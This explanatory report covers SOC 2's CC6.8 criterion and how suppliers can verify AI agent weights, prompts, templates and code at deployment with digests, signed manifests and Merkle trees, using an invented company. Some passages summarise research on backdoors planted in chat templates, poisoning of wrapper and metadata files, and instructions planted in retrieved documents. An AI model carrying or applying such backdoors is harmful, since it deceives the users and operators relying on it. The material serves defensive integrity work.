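# Verifying the integrity of AI agent code, prompts and model weights at deployment under SOC 2

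## SOC 2 and its criterion on unauthorized software

SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) is an audit report on a company's controls over the systems it uses to provide software or services to other businesses. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria, and independent accounting firms issue the reports. Business customers ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report more often than for any other audit report. Most of the report covers matters such as who can log in, how the company responds to incidents and what happens to old hard drives. One criterion, CC6.8, covers unauthorized or harmful software.

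Some suppliers now sell AI agents, which are language models joined to code, instructions and tools so that they can carry out tasks. An agent's behavior depends on its code, its weights (the model's learned numbers, stored in one or more large files) and its system prompt (the standing instructions the operator gives the model before any user input). Suppose a customer-support agent's system prompt allows refunds of up to 50 dollars without human approval. If somebody changes that limit to 5,000 dollars, the supplier has a very different agent in production, although every program on the server is unchanged.

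A customer would want to know that the supplier could detect such a change, and CC6.8 is the natural place to look in a SOC 2 report. But its wording dates from 2017, when few suppliers had system prompts.

### Who writes the report, and the two types

SOC 2 grew out of outsourcing. In 2011 the Journal of Accountancy described it as a way for organizations that outsource tasks to oversee the firms they hire, and for those firms to show in a widely accepted format that their controls work. In SOC 2, a control is a policy or procedure that helps a firm reach its objectives.

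The supplier's management first describes its system and the controls in it. An outside certified public accountant (CPA) then examines both and gives an opinion on them, an engagement the profession calls an examination. According to an appendix published by the US Department of Labor (2022), accountants judge the description against the AICPA's description criteria and the controls against a separate AICPA document, the trust services criteria. CC6.8 is one of the trust services criteria.

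AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) defines two types of report. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout a stated period, and it lists the accountant's tests and their results. According to *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report*, by the accounting firm Wolf & Company, Type 1 testing uses a single example per control, while Type 2 testing uses multiple samples from across the period. If a supplier checks its agent before every release and lists that check among its controls, a Type 1 report may rest on one release, while a Type 2 report would draw on several.

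The trust services criteria cover five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lists security as required and the other four as optional, but the AICPA text allows the accountant to report on any category, alone or in combination. A supplier cannot avoid CC6.8 by leaving out a category, because it is one of the common criteria (hence "CC"), which apply to all five. The AICPA allows a criterion to be left out if it is not relevant to the service, but only in limited circumstances, and it is hard to see how a software company could make that case for the one on unauthorized software.

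### How much a point of focus binds

Each criterion describes a result, and the company picks its own controls to achieve it. In *Get mappings relevant to the trust services criteria* (2020), the AICPA calls the criteria "outcome-based" and ties them to reasonable assurance, which is less than a guarantee. Under each criterion, the AICPA lists points of focus, which are considerations that help management and the accountant apply it. Colby (2023), in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, stresses that the criteria document does not define the company's controls.

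With antivirus software, for example, CC6.8 is the criterion and "Uses Antivirus and Anti-Malware Software" is one of its points of focus. The control is what the company does, such as running a particular scanner on every laptop and sending alerts to a named person who has to close them within a day. The accountant tests that control and then decides whether the company's controls together meet CC6.8.

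Points of focus are not requirements. The AICPA states that use of the criteria "does not require an assessment of whether each point of focus is addressed", and management may adapt or replace a point. The AICPA revised the points in 2022 without changing the criteria. In *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria and SOC 2* (2022), the accounting firm EY repeated that the points are not requirements. It added that the list is unlikely to be exhaustive for most companies, so a company should also consider whether it needs to meet points the AICPA did not list. In *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, the accounting firm Baker Tilly writes that what matters is whether the controls materially meet the criteria.

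A supplier of AI agents may run no antivirus software on its model servers and still meet CC6.8, if it has a good reason and another control in place. The same flexibility means it cannot exclude its model weights merely because no point of focus mentions them. In practice the flexibility probably favours the supplier, since an accountant who works through the familiar points of focus will find nothing about models.

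The criteria are professional standards for the accountant's work, not law, and they affect the supplier mostly through what its customers demand in contracts. Those contracts also help define what the supplier's controls must achieve. CC6.8, like many of the criteria, ends with "to meet the entity's objectives". The AICPA explains that in a SOC 2 examination, those objectives are the supplier's commitments to its customers and the system requirements that follow from them. A supplier that promises in writing to serve a customer only with reviewed model versions therefore needs controls that achieve this. If the supplier has promised nothing about its models, the accountant has much less to measure the controls against.

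### What CC6.8 asks for

CC6.8 calls for controls that "prevent or detect and act upon" the arrival of "unauthorized or malicious software". A company can therefore meet the criterion either by keeping such software out or by detecting it after it arrives and dealing with it. For example, a supplier could find an altered agent an hour after it starts and roll it back. That delay may be acceptable for a reporting tool but is less acceptable for an agent that pays refunds. The criterion also covers both unauthorized software that does no harm, such as a game on a server, and malicious software that passed every approval, such as a component with a hidden back door.

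The AICPA text lists five points of focus under the criterion. The oldest idea among them is that only authorized individuals should be able to install applications and software. On a laptop that means taking away administrator rights, and in production it usually means that only the release system's account can write to the servers. Cloudaware, a vendor of cloud-management software, gives what is probably the 2022 wording in *CC6.8 The entity implements controls to prevent or detect and act upon*, where the title of this point covers modification as well as installation. Including modification helps with agents, since a person can change a prompt without installing anything. Still, the point concerns who makes a change, and an authorized engineer can paste in the wrong text.

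The point of focus closest to verification calls for processes that detect changes to software and configuration parameters that may indicate unauthorized or malicious software. A system prompt in a configuration file fits that description reasonably well. A weight file fits less obviously, because the AICPA's glossary doesn't define software, so it is unclear whether weights and prompts count.

For change control, the company should put software into use through a "management-defined" process, which leaves much of the design to the company. CC6.8 does not require a second reviewer, a test suite or a record of exactly which bytes somebody approved, and a process that covers code but not prompts would still be management-defined.

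The remaining two points concern malware. One is that the company runs and maintains antivirus and anti-malware software. The other is that it scans information assets that come into its custody from outside, or return to it, and removes malware and other unauthorized software before the assets go onto the network. This second point covers a laptop that a contractor returns, but it also covers model weights that a supplier downloads from a public repository. The AICPA defines information assets to include data as well as software, so the weights qualify whether they are treated as one or the other. The supplier should scan them, although a scan may be limited in what it can find.

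CC7.1 and CC8.1 overlap with CC6.8. CC7.1 covers monitoring for configuration changes that introduce new vulnerabilities and for exposure to newly discovered ones. Its points of focus include file integrity monitoring as an example of how to detect unauthorized modifications. CC8.1 covers change management, from authorization and design through testing and approval to implementation, for "infrastructure, data, software, and procedures". A supplier could argue that model weights fall outside CC6.8 because they are data rather than software, but CC8.1 covers both.

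This section describes the criteria in use at the end of 2026. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the AICPA has proposed a revision with points of focus on AI.

### How suppliers meet it for ordinary software

For ordinary programs, companies usually meet CC6.8 with a mix of endpoint protection, file integrity monitoring and reviewed releases. A supplier of agents should have these controls too, but each is limited by what it checks.

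Endpoint protection is a program on each laptop and server that looks for malware. It compares files with patterns from known malware, checks each file's reputation and, in most modern products, also monitors running programs for behavior such as encrypting a whole disk. (The patterns are called "signatures", but they are unrelated to the cryptographic signatures described below.) This approach has a known weakness even for normal code. The US standards agency NIST warns, in guidance reproduced by myctrl.tools, that such tools cannot always detect malicious code inside custom-built software, such as a back door or a logic bomb (code that does damage when a certain condition is met). In the same guidance, NIST suggests that thorough integrity controls may stop unauthorized code from running.

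Scanners that look for known malicious code are almost useless on model weights. A weight file is mostly a very long list of numbers, which do nothing until separate software loads them and multiplies them with an input. The model's behaviour results from billions of these operations together. Training a model to misbehave when it meets a certain phrase changes the numbers slightly, but adds no sequence of instructions that a scanner could recognise from an earlier case. Some weight file formats can also carry executable code, which a scanner may detect, but that code is separate from the model. A scanner has even less to look for in a prompt, since an instruction such as "Refund up to 5,000 dollars" is ordinary English and would be harmless on any other machine.

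File integrity monitoring comes closer to what an agent needs. The tool computes and stores a short fingerprint of every file on a list, recomputes the fingerprints later and raises an alert when one differs. It works on model weights if somebody has put the weight file on the list. But it compares each file with an earlier state that may never have been approved. A new cloud server may fetch its weights from remote storage each time it starts, which leaves no earlier state to compare with. And if the supplier keeps the system prompt in a database and edits it through a web page, changing the refund limit in the prompt doesn't change any monitored file. Even a timely alert shows only that the bytes are different, so somebody still has to work out whether the change was an approved release and what it does.

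In a reviewed release, a developer proposes a change, a colleague reads the differences line by line, automated tests run, and the release system puts the result into production. This is probably the strongest of the usual controls for code, because the reviewer can see what the change does. The reviewer can also read a prompt, if prompts go through the same process, though nobody can tell from the text alone how a model will respond to a new sentence. Reviewers learn nothing from comparing model weights line by line, since a new version may differ from the old one in every one of its billions of numbers. They instead approve a name, such as "support-model-v7", together with some test results. This review cannot confirm that the file that later reaches the server under that name is the one the team tested.

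### Digests and signatures

Answering it requires a way to identify exact bytes. The standard tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns an input of practically any length into a short, fixed-length output called a digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same input always gives the same digest, so two people can check that they have the same 140-gigabyte file by comparing digests.

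Changing a single bit of the input gives an unrelated digest. The words "hello" and "Hello" differ, in the usual computer encoding, by exactly one bit. The SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The reason lies in how the function works:

1. It pads the input and cuts it into blocks of 512 bits.
2. It keeps an internal state of 256 bits, which starts from fixed values.
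3. It mixes each block into the state over 64 rounds, in which it shifts bits around, combines them and adds numbers so that the carries spread.
4. The state after the last block is the digest.

A changed bit alters a few bits of the state in the round where it enters. Those bits alter more in the next round, and after a few dozen rounds about half of the state is different. Every later block then starts from the altered state. A changed refund limit and a changed weight both show up this way, regardless of what they mean.

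Some different files must share a digest, since there are more possible files than digests, but they are hard to find. To replace an approved weight file with another that has the same SHA-256 digest, an attacker would need more than 2^200 attempts by any known method, which no computer can make. An attacker who prepares both files in advance, submits the good one for approval and later substitutes the other has an easier task, but still needs around 2^128 attempts. Researchers have produced pairs of files with matching digests for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so a release process should not rely on either.

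If the approved digest is stored in the same folder as the weights, anyone who can replace the weights can also replace the digest, and the comparison will still succeed. Public-key signatures address this problem. The party that releases the file creates two mathematically linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. It signs the file by feeding the file's digest and the private key into a signing algorithm, which returns a short value called the signature. Anyone with the public key can then run a verification algorithm to check the signature against the file's digest. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes. If even one bit of the file changes, its digest changes and the old signature fails.

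The guarantee depends on the private key staying secret and the verifier having the right public key. An attacker can make anything pass verification by stealing the private key or by persuading the verifier to accept the attacker's own public key.

### Integrity, authenticity and safety

Digests and signatures support two claims about a file, integrity and authenticity. Integrity means that the bytes are the approved ones. A supplier shows this by computing the digest of what is about to run and comparing it with a digest that it recorded at approval and stored safely. (The AICPA's category of "processing integrity" is broader and covers whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorized.) Authenticity means that a particular party released the bytes, which a valid signature shows. The AICPA's glossary includes both in its definition of authentication, which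 covers verifying "the source and integrity of data".

A file can have either authenticity or integrity without the other. Last year's model weights, with their original signature, are still authentic, but they don't match the version the supplier approved last week. A supplier can also download an unsigned model from a stranger, test it, record its digest and approve it. The supplier can then check the file's integrity without knowing who made it.

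Neither a digest nor a signature shows that a file is safe, meaning that it does no harm when it runs. This matters for CC6.8, which covers both unauthorized and malicious software. Comparing digests is a strong control against unauthorized software, because software is authorized if somebody approved those exact bytes. It is a control against malicious software only to the extent that the approvers would have caught the malice. Approvers can also miss plain mistakes. If a manager means to raise the refund limit to $500 but types 5,000 and approves the release, every digest will match, every signature will verify, and the agent will pay refunds of up to $5,000.

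## The parts of an agent that need an approved version

A supplier needs a list of files before it can compare their digests. For an ordinary program, the build system produces most of that list. But several of the files that shape an agent's behavior are stored elsewhere, such as in a downloaded model folder or a database behind a settings page, so it is easy to leave one out.

Tillbrook, a company invented for this example, sells a customer-support agent to online shops. It runs the agent on its own servers with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The model has 70 billion weights at two bytes each, or 140 GB. The agent answers questions about orders, and its refund limit is again 50 dollars. The table lists the agent's parts, with rough frequencies for a company of this kind.

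| Part | Who can change it | How often it changes | What a change can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's publisher, Tillbrook's machine-learning team | Every few months | Alter any behavior, including the response to a single phrase |
| Adapter | Machine-learning team | Every few weeks | Alter how the agent handles the tasks Tillbrook trained it for |
| Tokenizer | Publisher, machine-learning team | Only with a new model | Make the model misread its input |
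| Chat template | Publisher, anyone who repackages the model, machine-learning team | Rarely | Add hidden instructions to a conversation |
| Generation settings | Machine-learning team, developers | Every few weeks | Shorten the model's reasoning or make answers more random |
| Serving container | Infrastructure engineers | Monthly | Load different files, or shift answers slightly |
| Agent code and dependencies | Developers, maintainers of outside libraries | Daily or weekly | Remove limits, misuse tools, leak passwords |
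| System prompt | Developers, product managers | Weekly | Change the rules, such as the refund limit |
| Tool descriptions | Developers, outside tool providers | Weekly, or whenever a provider updates them | Make the agent pick the wrong tool |
| Memory and retrieved documents | The agent, customers, support staff | Constantly | Supply false facts or planted instructions |

### The model's files

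The weights matter most, and they are also the easiest part to keep fixed. Tillbrook doesn't train its own base model, so the base weights change only when it moves to a new version. It did train an adapter, a small file of extra weights that specializes the model, on old support conversations. The server combines the adapter with the base weights. The adapter is 160 MB, about a thousandth of the size of the base weights, so retraining it takes little compute. If Tillbrook checks only the base weights, somebody can still change how the agent handles refunds by replacing the adapter.

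A model works on numbers, so a tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces (tokens) and looks up a number for each. If somebody swapped the numbers for "approve" and "deny" in that lookup table, the model would get "deny" where the shop wrote "approve", and vice versa, even though the weights and the prompt had not changed.

The chat template is a small program that combines the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the conversation into one text, in the format the model learned in training. It runs every time the agent calls the model. According to *BadTemplate* (2026), the template usually ships in the same package as the tokenizer and the weights, and an attacker who controls it can add text to the system prompt without the user noticing.

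Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, altered only the chat template in eighteen open-weight models. When a message contained a phrase they had chosen, the models' factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average. They measured no loss of accuracy when the phrase was absent. The altered files also passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. Strangers can often make such a change, because publishers typically release full-size weights and volunteers repackage them into the smaller files that many companies run.

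Generation settings control how the model produces an answer, such as how random the wording is and how much the model reasons first. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code, its coding agent, from high to medium on March 4, 2026, because long reasoning made the program look frozen. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

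### The code around the model

The serving container holds the program that loads the weights and runs the model, and the libraries that program needs. Even a routine update can change how the program rounds numbers, which can occasionally change an answer. The agent code calls the model, runs the model's tool calls and enforces any limits the developers wrote into it.

Anthropic's second change was in the agent code. On March 26 it released an update that was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the program cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude Code forgetful and repetitive. The update had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

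Dependencies are the outside libraries that the agent code uses, and their maintainers can change them without asking Tillbrook. In March 2026 attackers published a malicious release of LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to different model providers. *AI Supply Chain Integrity* (Hemingway, 2026) reports an estimate that the release put 500,000 credentials at risk. A server that installs the latest version of each library when it starts could install such a release even if nobody at Tillbrook had changed anything. Tillbrook therefore installs exact versions when it builds the container, and the container's digest covers them.

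### Prompts and tool descriptions

The system prompt is probably the easiest part to change, since anyone who can write English can edit it. In the third Claude Code change, on April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that limited most final answers to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25. Weeks of testing had shown no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

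InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the three changes did not affect the model weights, so a customer who asked only for the model version would have learned nothing about them. A check against approved versions would also have passed, because Anthropic had approved all three. The changes reached different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline. A record of the exact release behind each conversation would probably have made them easier to separate.

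Two changes to Grok, xAI's chatbot, were made without approval. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 an employee changed Grok's system prompt without asking anyone for confirmation, adding an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Three months later, somebody made a change that, in xAI's words, published by VentureBeat, directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI had a review process for prompts by then, but the change bypassed it, according to the company's statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

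Tool descriptions are short texts that explain what each tool does and which values it takes. The model reads them to choose a tool. Suppose the description of Tillbrook's refund tool reads "use after the shop confirms the return", and somebody changes it to "use when the customer asks for a refund". The agent will pay refunds earlier, even though the tool's code hasn't changed. If another company hosts a tool, that company can also edit the description, so Tillbrook needs its own approved copy to compare it against.

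### Memory and retrieved documents

Tillbrook's agent stores notes about each customer and reads them in later conversations. It also searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. The notes and documents both affect its behavior as much as a prompt can. Hemingway lists the document collection as a route for attackers, who can plant instructions in it for the agent to follow.

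Tillbrook cannot freeze the notes at an approved digest, because the memory could then hold nothing new. It can freeze the rules and code that decide what enters the memory. It can also log each new note with its time and source conversation, so that staff can trace and delete a bad one, and it can keep daily copies to restore from. Finally, it can write the 50-dollar limit into the refund tool, so that the tool rejects a larger amount regardless of what the model has read.

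Tillbrook can review the shop's refund policy and record its digest like any other file, because the policy changes only a few times a year. Customer messages and order records change by the minute, so they need the looser controls.

### Which parts are software under CC6.8

The AICPA doesn't define "software", so CC6.8 may not cover every part of an agent. Agent code, its dependencies and the serving container are clearly software. The chat template is too, because it is a program, even though it comes in a folder of model files. Whether the weights, the adapter, the prompt and the other text files count as software is disputed.

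On a narrow reading, weights are data and prompts are configuration. The AICPA's glossary divides a system into infrastructure, software, people, processes and data, so data is separate from software by definition. *Navigating Changes to the SOC 2 Guide*, a presentation by the accounting firm BDO, shows nearly the same division in the system description that management writes. CC8.1, on change management, mentions both data and software, while CC6.8 mentions only software, and a careful reader would assume that its drafters left data out on purpose. A broader reading also raises a practical worry, because if every file that affects behavior counts as software, a shop's price list does too.

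The broad reading is based on what these files do. Tillbrook wrote the refund limit as a sentence in the prompt, where a traditional programmer would have written a line of code. It would be odd if writing a rule in English instead of code exempted it from CC6.8. The weights affect more of the agent's behavior than a price list does, because they determine how it responds to everything it reads. NIST names model weights and configuration settings as AI system components in its plans for AI security controls, though that shows only that they need protection.

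The point of focus that mentions configuration parameters also supports the broad reading, but less than it seems to, because a changed setting counts there only as a sign that bad software may be present. A manager who edits a prompt without approval has changed a configuration parameter, but there may be no bad software to find.

The narrow reading is closer to the text, so a supplier shouldn't rely on its accountant choosing the broad one, even though that fits the purpose better. Under the narrow reading, CC8.1 would still apply to new weights, and CC7.1 would help with detection, since one of its points of focus mentions unauthorized changes to "critical system files, configuration files, or content files". But no criterion would plainly require Tillbrook to compare its weights with the approved ones before the agent starts. Tillbrook can avoid the argument by promising its customers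 that it runs only approved versions of every part and by listing the comparison among its controls.

The AICPA's proposed revision may not settle the question. *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (Fitzgerald, 2026) describes a new point of focus on third-party components that would cover "hardware, software, AI models, APIs, and plugins". That would bring models into the criteria, but listed alongside software. The revision would apply to engagements that begin on or after December 31, 2027, and guidance on applying the criteria to AI components is still being developed.

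### Signing only some of the files

A supplier might sign the weights but leave the small text files around them unsigned. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) tests how much protection that gives against an attack that alters two kinds of file, a wrapper (code and templates that build the prompt and format the answer) and metadata (settings that the wrapper reads). Each altered file looks harmless when inspected alone, and the hidden behavior appears only when the two run together.

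The researchers compared clean files, altered metadata alone, an altered wrapper alone, and both alterations together. They tested 75 configurations across fifteen open and closed models and left the weights unchanged. The hidden behavior was deliberately mild, such as adding a banner to the answer. The trigger worked every time its conditions were met. The table shows how often the altered output still got through, as a range across the fifteen models.

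| Defense | Altered output got through |
|---|---|
| None | 90–100% |
| Inspecting the metadata | 71–80% |
| Scanning the wrapper | 69–78% |
| Filtering prompts and answers | 66–76% |
| Signing the weights, containers or packages only | 73–82% |

Partial signing gave the least protection of the four defenses. The exact size of its effect means little, because signing files that the attacker never touched should not lower the attack's success rate, and Arif and colleagues attribute rates below 100% to how each task displays, reads and filters answers. Ordinary quality tests might also have missed the attack, because the altered pair changed the score by less than two percentage points on six of the seven benchmarks.

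If the supplier signs the whole bundle, including the wrapper and metadata, and verifies it before use, the attack fails because any later change to either file invalidates the signature. The paper argues this from how signing works and did not measure it. The argument is sound but covers only changes made after signing. In the paper's scenario, the attacker uploads an altered bundle to a public site, and a company that downloads and signs that bundle signs the attacker's changes too. The paper did measure a related defense, which compares the running wrapper with a trusted digest. It blocked the altered wrapper, provided the digest came from a clean copy, and added less than 0.5% to the response time.

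### Tillbrook's release manifest

Tillbrook's manifest therefore lists every file it can freeze. The digests below are invented and shortened to the first 8 of their 64 characters.

```
release      support-agent 2026-11-18
approved by  release manager; head of support
hash         SHA-256

4be09a17  weights/model-00001-of-00030.safetensors
c2716fd5  weights/model-00002-of-00030.safetensors
   ...    (27 more weight files)
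81d3ae60  weights/model-00030-of-00030.safetensors
f05b92c8  weights/model.safetensors.index.json
37ac1e4d  weights/config.json
a96e0b73  weights/generation_config.json
5d18f7c2  adapter/adapter_model.safetensors
e3470ba9  adapter/adapter_config.json
0c8fd261  tokenizer/tokenizer.json
b7195e3a  tokenizer/chat_template.jinja
62fa84d0  images/serving-engine
d94c3b16  images/agent-code
1e6a07f5  prompt/system_prompt.txt
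98b2dc4e  tools/tool_descriptions.json
2fc7d058  documents/refund_policy.md
73e5a10b  memory/write_rules.yaml
```

The manifest covers 43 items, 30 of which hold the main weights. The index file records which weights are in which file, and `config.json` describes the model's structure. The adapter has its own settings file, which controls how strongly it affects the model. The two images are container images, and the last line holds the rules for what the agent may store in memory. The manifest does not include the customer notes. Tillbrook signs the manifest, so one signature covers all 43 items.

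The manifest lists files that were approved as a combination as well as individually. Tillbrook may have approved one prompt in October and a new adapter in November without ever testing the two together. That mixture would pass if Tillbrook compared each file with a list of everything it had ever approved, but it fails when compared with the manifest. Combinations matter in practice. The instruction that hurt Claude Code in April, for example, did so together with other prompt changes. The comparison should also reject any file the manifest doesn't list, since a second adapter in the folder could change the agent while all 43 digests still match.

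### AI bills of materials

A bill of materials is an inventory of a product's components in a standard format that programs can read. Two widely used formats now cover AI. CycloneDX, from the security nonprofit OWASP, has a form for machine learning called ML-BOM, which can record a model's name, version, supplier, license, architecture, training datasets, test results and known limitations. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added profiles for AI and datasets in version 3.0. These profiles record similar information, have fields for training methods and energy use, and can link a model to its training and test datasets.

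Such an inventory helps a company find the products affected by a bad component. After the LiteLLM attack, a company with up-to-date bills of materials could have searched them for the malicious version and quickly found its affected products. The inventory also gives customers information about datasets and licenses that Tillbrook's manifest leaves out.

Both formats have a place for digests, but suppliers can leave it empty. Even a complete bill of materials only records what the supplier believes it is running. If somebody replaces the adapter on a server, the document stays the same, and the change goes unnoticed until a program computes the adapter's digest and compares it with the recorded one. RAND, a research organization, lists a central inventory of production models and verification with hashes and signatures as separate controls for model weights. If Tillbrook gives its accountant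 a bill of materials as evidence for CC6.8, the accountant should also ask for the results of the digest comparison.

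## Hashing and signing model weights

Tillbrook's manifest lists its 30 main weight files separately, although a single SHA-256 digest of all 140 GB, joined end to end, would take up less space. If a single digest failed to match, nobody could tell which file had changed. It would also be slow to compute, because SHA-256 needs the state from one block before it can start on the next, so a server with 64 processor cores could use only one of them. And the digest wouldn't record where one file ends and the next begins. Somebody could move the last thousand bytes of one file to the start of the next without changing the digest, and the server would then load two broken files.

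### Combining file digests

With a digest for each file, the server can hash the files in parallel, identify which one changed, and skip files it doesn't need. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives the example of a site that offers the same model in several formats. A user who downloads one format can check only those files.

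Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that signing each file separately would again allow the mixed releases that the manifest is meant to prevent. CoSAI therefore recommends one signature over the whole manifest.

To sign the manifest, a program first reduces it to one digest. The simplest method is a list hash, which treats the manifest as a text and hashes that text:

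R = H(n₁ ‖ d₁ ‖ n₂ ‖ d₂ ‖ … ‖ n₄₃ ‖ d₄₃)

Here H is SHA-256, nᵢ is the name of a file, dᵢ is its digest, and ‖ means joining with a separator. If a file changes, its digest changes, and so does R. The manifest is only a few kilobytes, so this last step takes no noticeable time. Both sides must write the list in exactly the same way, because a different order or an extra space would give a different R for identical files. CoSAI's guidance is therefore to convert the manifest to a fixed standard form before signing.

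With a Merkle tree, the program instead hashes each pair of neighboring digests together, then hashes pairs of the results, until one digest, the root, remains. The example below uses four weight files (shards) and shows the digests Tillbrook approved next to those the server computed. The digests are again invented, and shortened to four characters.

```
                  approved    on the server
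root              7d20        f3b9    differs
  left pair       a915        a915
    shard 1       4be0        4be0
    shard 2       c271        c271
  right pair      58ec        06d7    differs
    shard 3       90d4        e83a    differs
    shard 4       2a7f        2a7f
```

The roots differ, so something has changed. The digests for the left pair match, so shards 1 and 2 are unchanged. The digests for the right pair differ, and comparing the digests one level down shows that shard 3 changed. This search requires the approved digests from every level, because the approved root alone can't show which shard changed.

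For four files, or even 43, a plain list of digests works as well as the tree. The tree is more useful when the pieces are small and numerous. If Tillbrook split its 140 GB into blocks of 8,192 bytes, it would have about 17 million blocks, and a list of their digests would take up roughly 550 MB. To check one block against a trusted root, a server needs only the neighboring digest at each of 25 levels, or 800 bytes in total. If one block changes, the program recomputes only the 25 digests above it.

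### How long hashing takes

The server has to read and hash every byte of the model before it can compare hashes, and operators may be tempted to skip this step when models are large. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report that GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights, takes 34 seconds to save and up to 26 seconds to hash on a CPU, depending on the hash function. They argue that such delays make users choose between speed and security.

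Their program, Sentry, hashes the weights on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model. It cuts them into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once and combines the digests in a Merkle tree. The table shows how much faster this was than ordinary sequential hashing on a 64-core CPU, the AMD Threadripper PRO 5995WX.

| Hash function and GPU | Models | Speedup over the CPU |
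|---|---|---|
| SHA-256, NVIDIA RTX A6000 | All five tested | 1.1 to 30 times |
| SHA-256, NVIDIA A100 | GPT2-XL | up to 52.4 times |
| SHA-3, NVIDIA RTX A6000 | GPT2-XL | up to 269 times |

Users of SHA-256 should expect a smaller speedup than the "orders of magnitude" in the paper's abstract. Modern Intel and AMD processors have special instructions for SHA-256, so the CPU baseline was much faster with it than with SHA-3. Sequential hashing also leaves most of a 64-core processor idle. Tillbrook could hash its 30 weight files on 30 cores and get much of the speedup without a GPU.

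The method matters as well as the hardware. One version of Sentry copies all the weights into a single block of memory, which took an extra 8.6 GB for GPT2-XL. Another reads the weights in place and needed only an extra 54 MB. The second version was also the fastest in most tests, and it's probably the only practical one for a model of Tillbrook's size.

Sentry hashes the weights in GPU memory, and its digest is the root of a hash tree. That digest won't match the SHA-256 digest of the file on disk, so the publisher has to compute a digest the way Sentry does and sign it. Sentry's digest also doesn't cover the tokenizer or the chat template, which never reach the GPU as weights, so Tillbrook would still need its manifest for those.

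Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs proposed a similar system in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (October 2025). They wrote hashing code for Intel's Xe GPUs and expect it to cut the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. They also estimate that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 model variants of 50 GB each. Both figures are estimates, not benchmark results, and they are slightly inconsistent. The second implies that a CPU hashes 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second and would finish a 100 GB model in about a minute, but elsewhere the paper says this takes several minutes.

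The paper also mentions a latency below one millisecond per gigabyte. That could only apply to weights already in GPU memory, since the paper gives the speed of the connection between a server's main memory and its GPU as 32 GB per second. At that rate, moving Tillbrook's weights to the GPU would take more than four seconds.

At the speeds the Intel estimate implies, a single CPU core would hash Tillbrook's 140 GB in 50 to 100 seconds. That's tolerable for a release every few weeks but annoying for a company that starts new servers whenever traffic rises. Hashing the files while they download can avoid much of this delay. Hashing on a GPU is a convenience for a company with one model and makes more sense for one that checks thousands of models or wants to recheck the weights while they are in use.

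### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

A digest from any of these methods still needs a signature, in a format that the publisher and the user agree on. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which develops security tools for open-source software, released version 1.0 of a program for signing models. Two months later, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) published the program's file format as a standard that other tools can follow, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The four authors work at Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA.

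The program builds an OMS signature in four steps:

1. It computes the digest of every file in the model's folder, with SHA-256 or a similar function, and writes the file names and digests into a manifest.
2. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement. In-toto is a standard format for claims about software, and a statement links a claim to the digests of the files it concerns.
3. It signs the statement and puts statement and signature together in an envelope. The envelope format, DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope), also signs a label for the type of content, so nobody can pass off a signature on one kind of document as a signature on another.
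4. It wraps the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, which adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate. (Sigstore is an open-source signing project.)

The result is one small file, usually called `model.sig`, next to the weights:

```
model.sig (Sigstore bundle)
  verification material: public key, or certificate and log entry
  DSSE envelope
    signature
    in-toto statement
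      model-00001-of-00030.safetensors   4be09a17...
      model-00002-of-00030.safetensors   c2716fd5...
      ...
      chat_template.jinja                b7195e3a...
```

Keeping the signature in a separate file lets the publisher sign the model without changing it. CoSAI considered storing the signature inside the model file, but every format would then need its own method, and new formats keep appearing.

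Red Hat's walkthrough demonstrates the OMS format on Granite 3.2, a small open model from IBM. The signed folder verifies successfully at first. After the settings file `config.json` is deleted, verification fails with a signature mismatch, although the weights are intact. OMS therefore makes it easy to avoid the partial signing that did badly in the tests by Arif and colleagues, provided the publisher signs the whole folder.

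Tillbrook would work with two OMS signatures, the model publisher's and its own. The publisher may have signed the original files, in which case Tillbrook can check that signature when it downloads them. That signature doesn't include Tillbrook's adapter or settings, so Tillbrook signs the finished set under its own name. CoSAI asks for a new signature after every such change, including quantization, because the new files have digests that the old signature doesn't cover.

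### Own key, certificate or keyless signing

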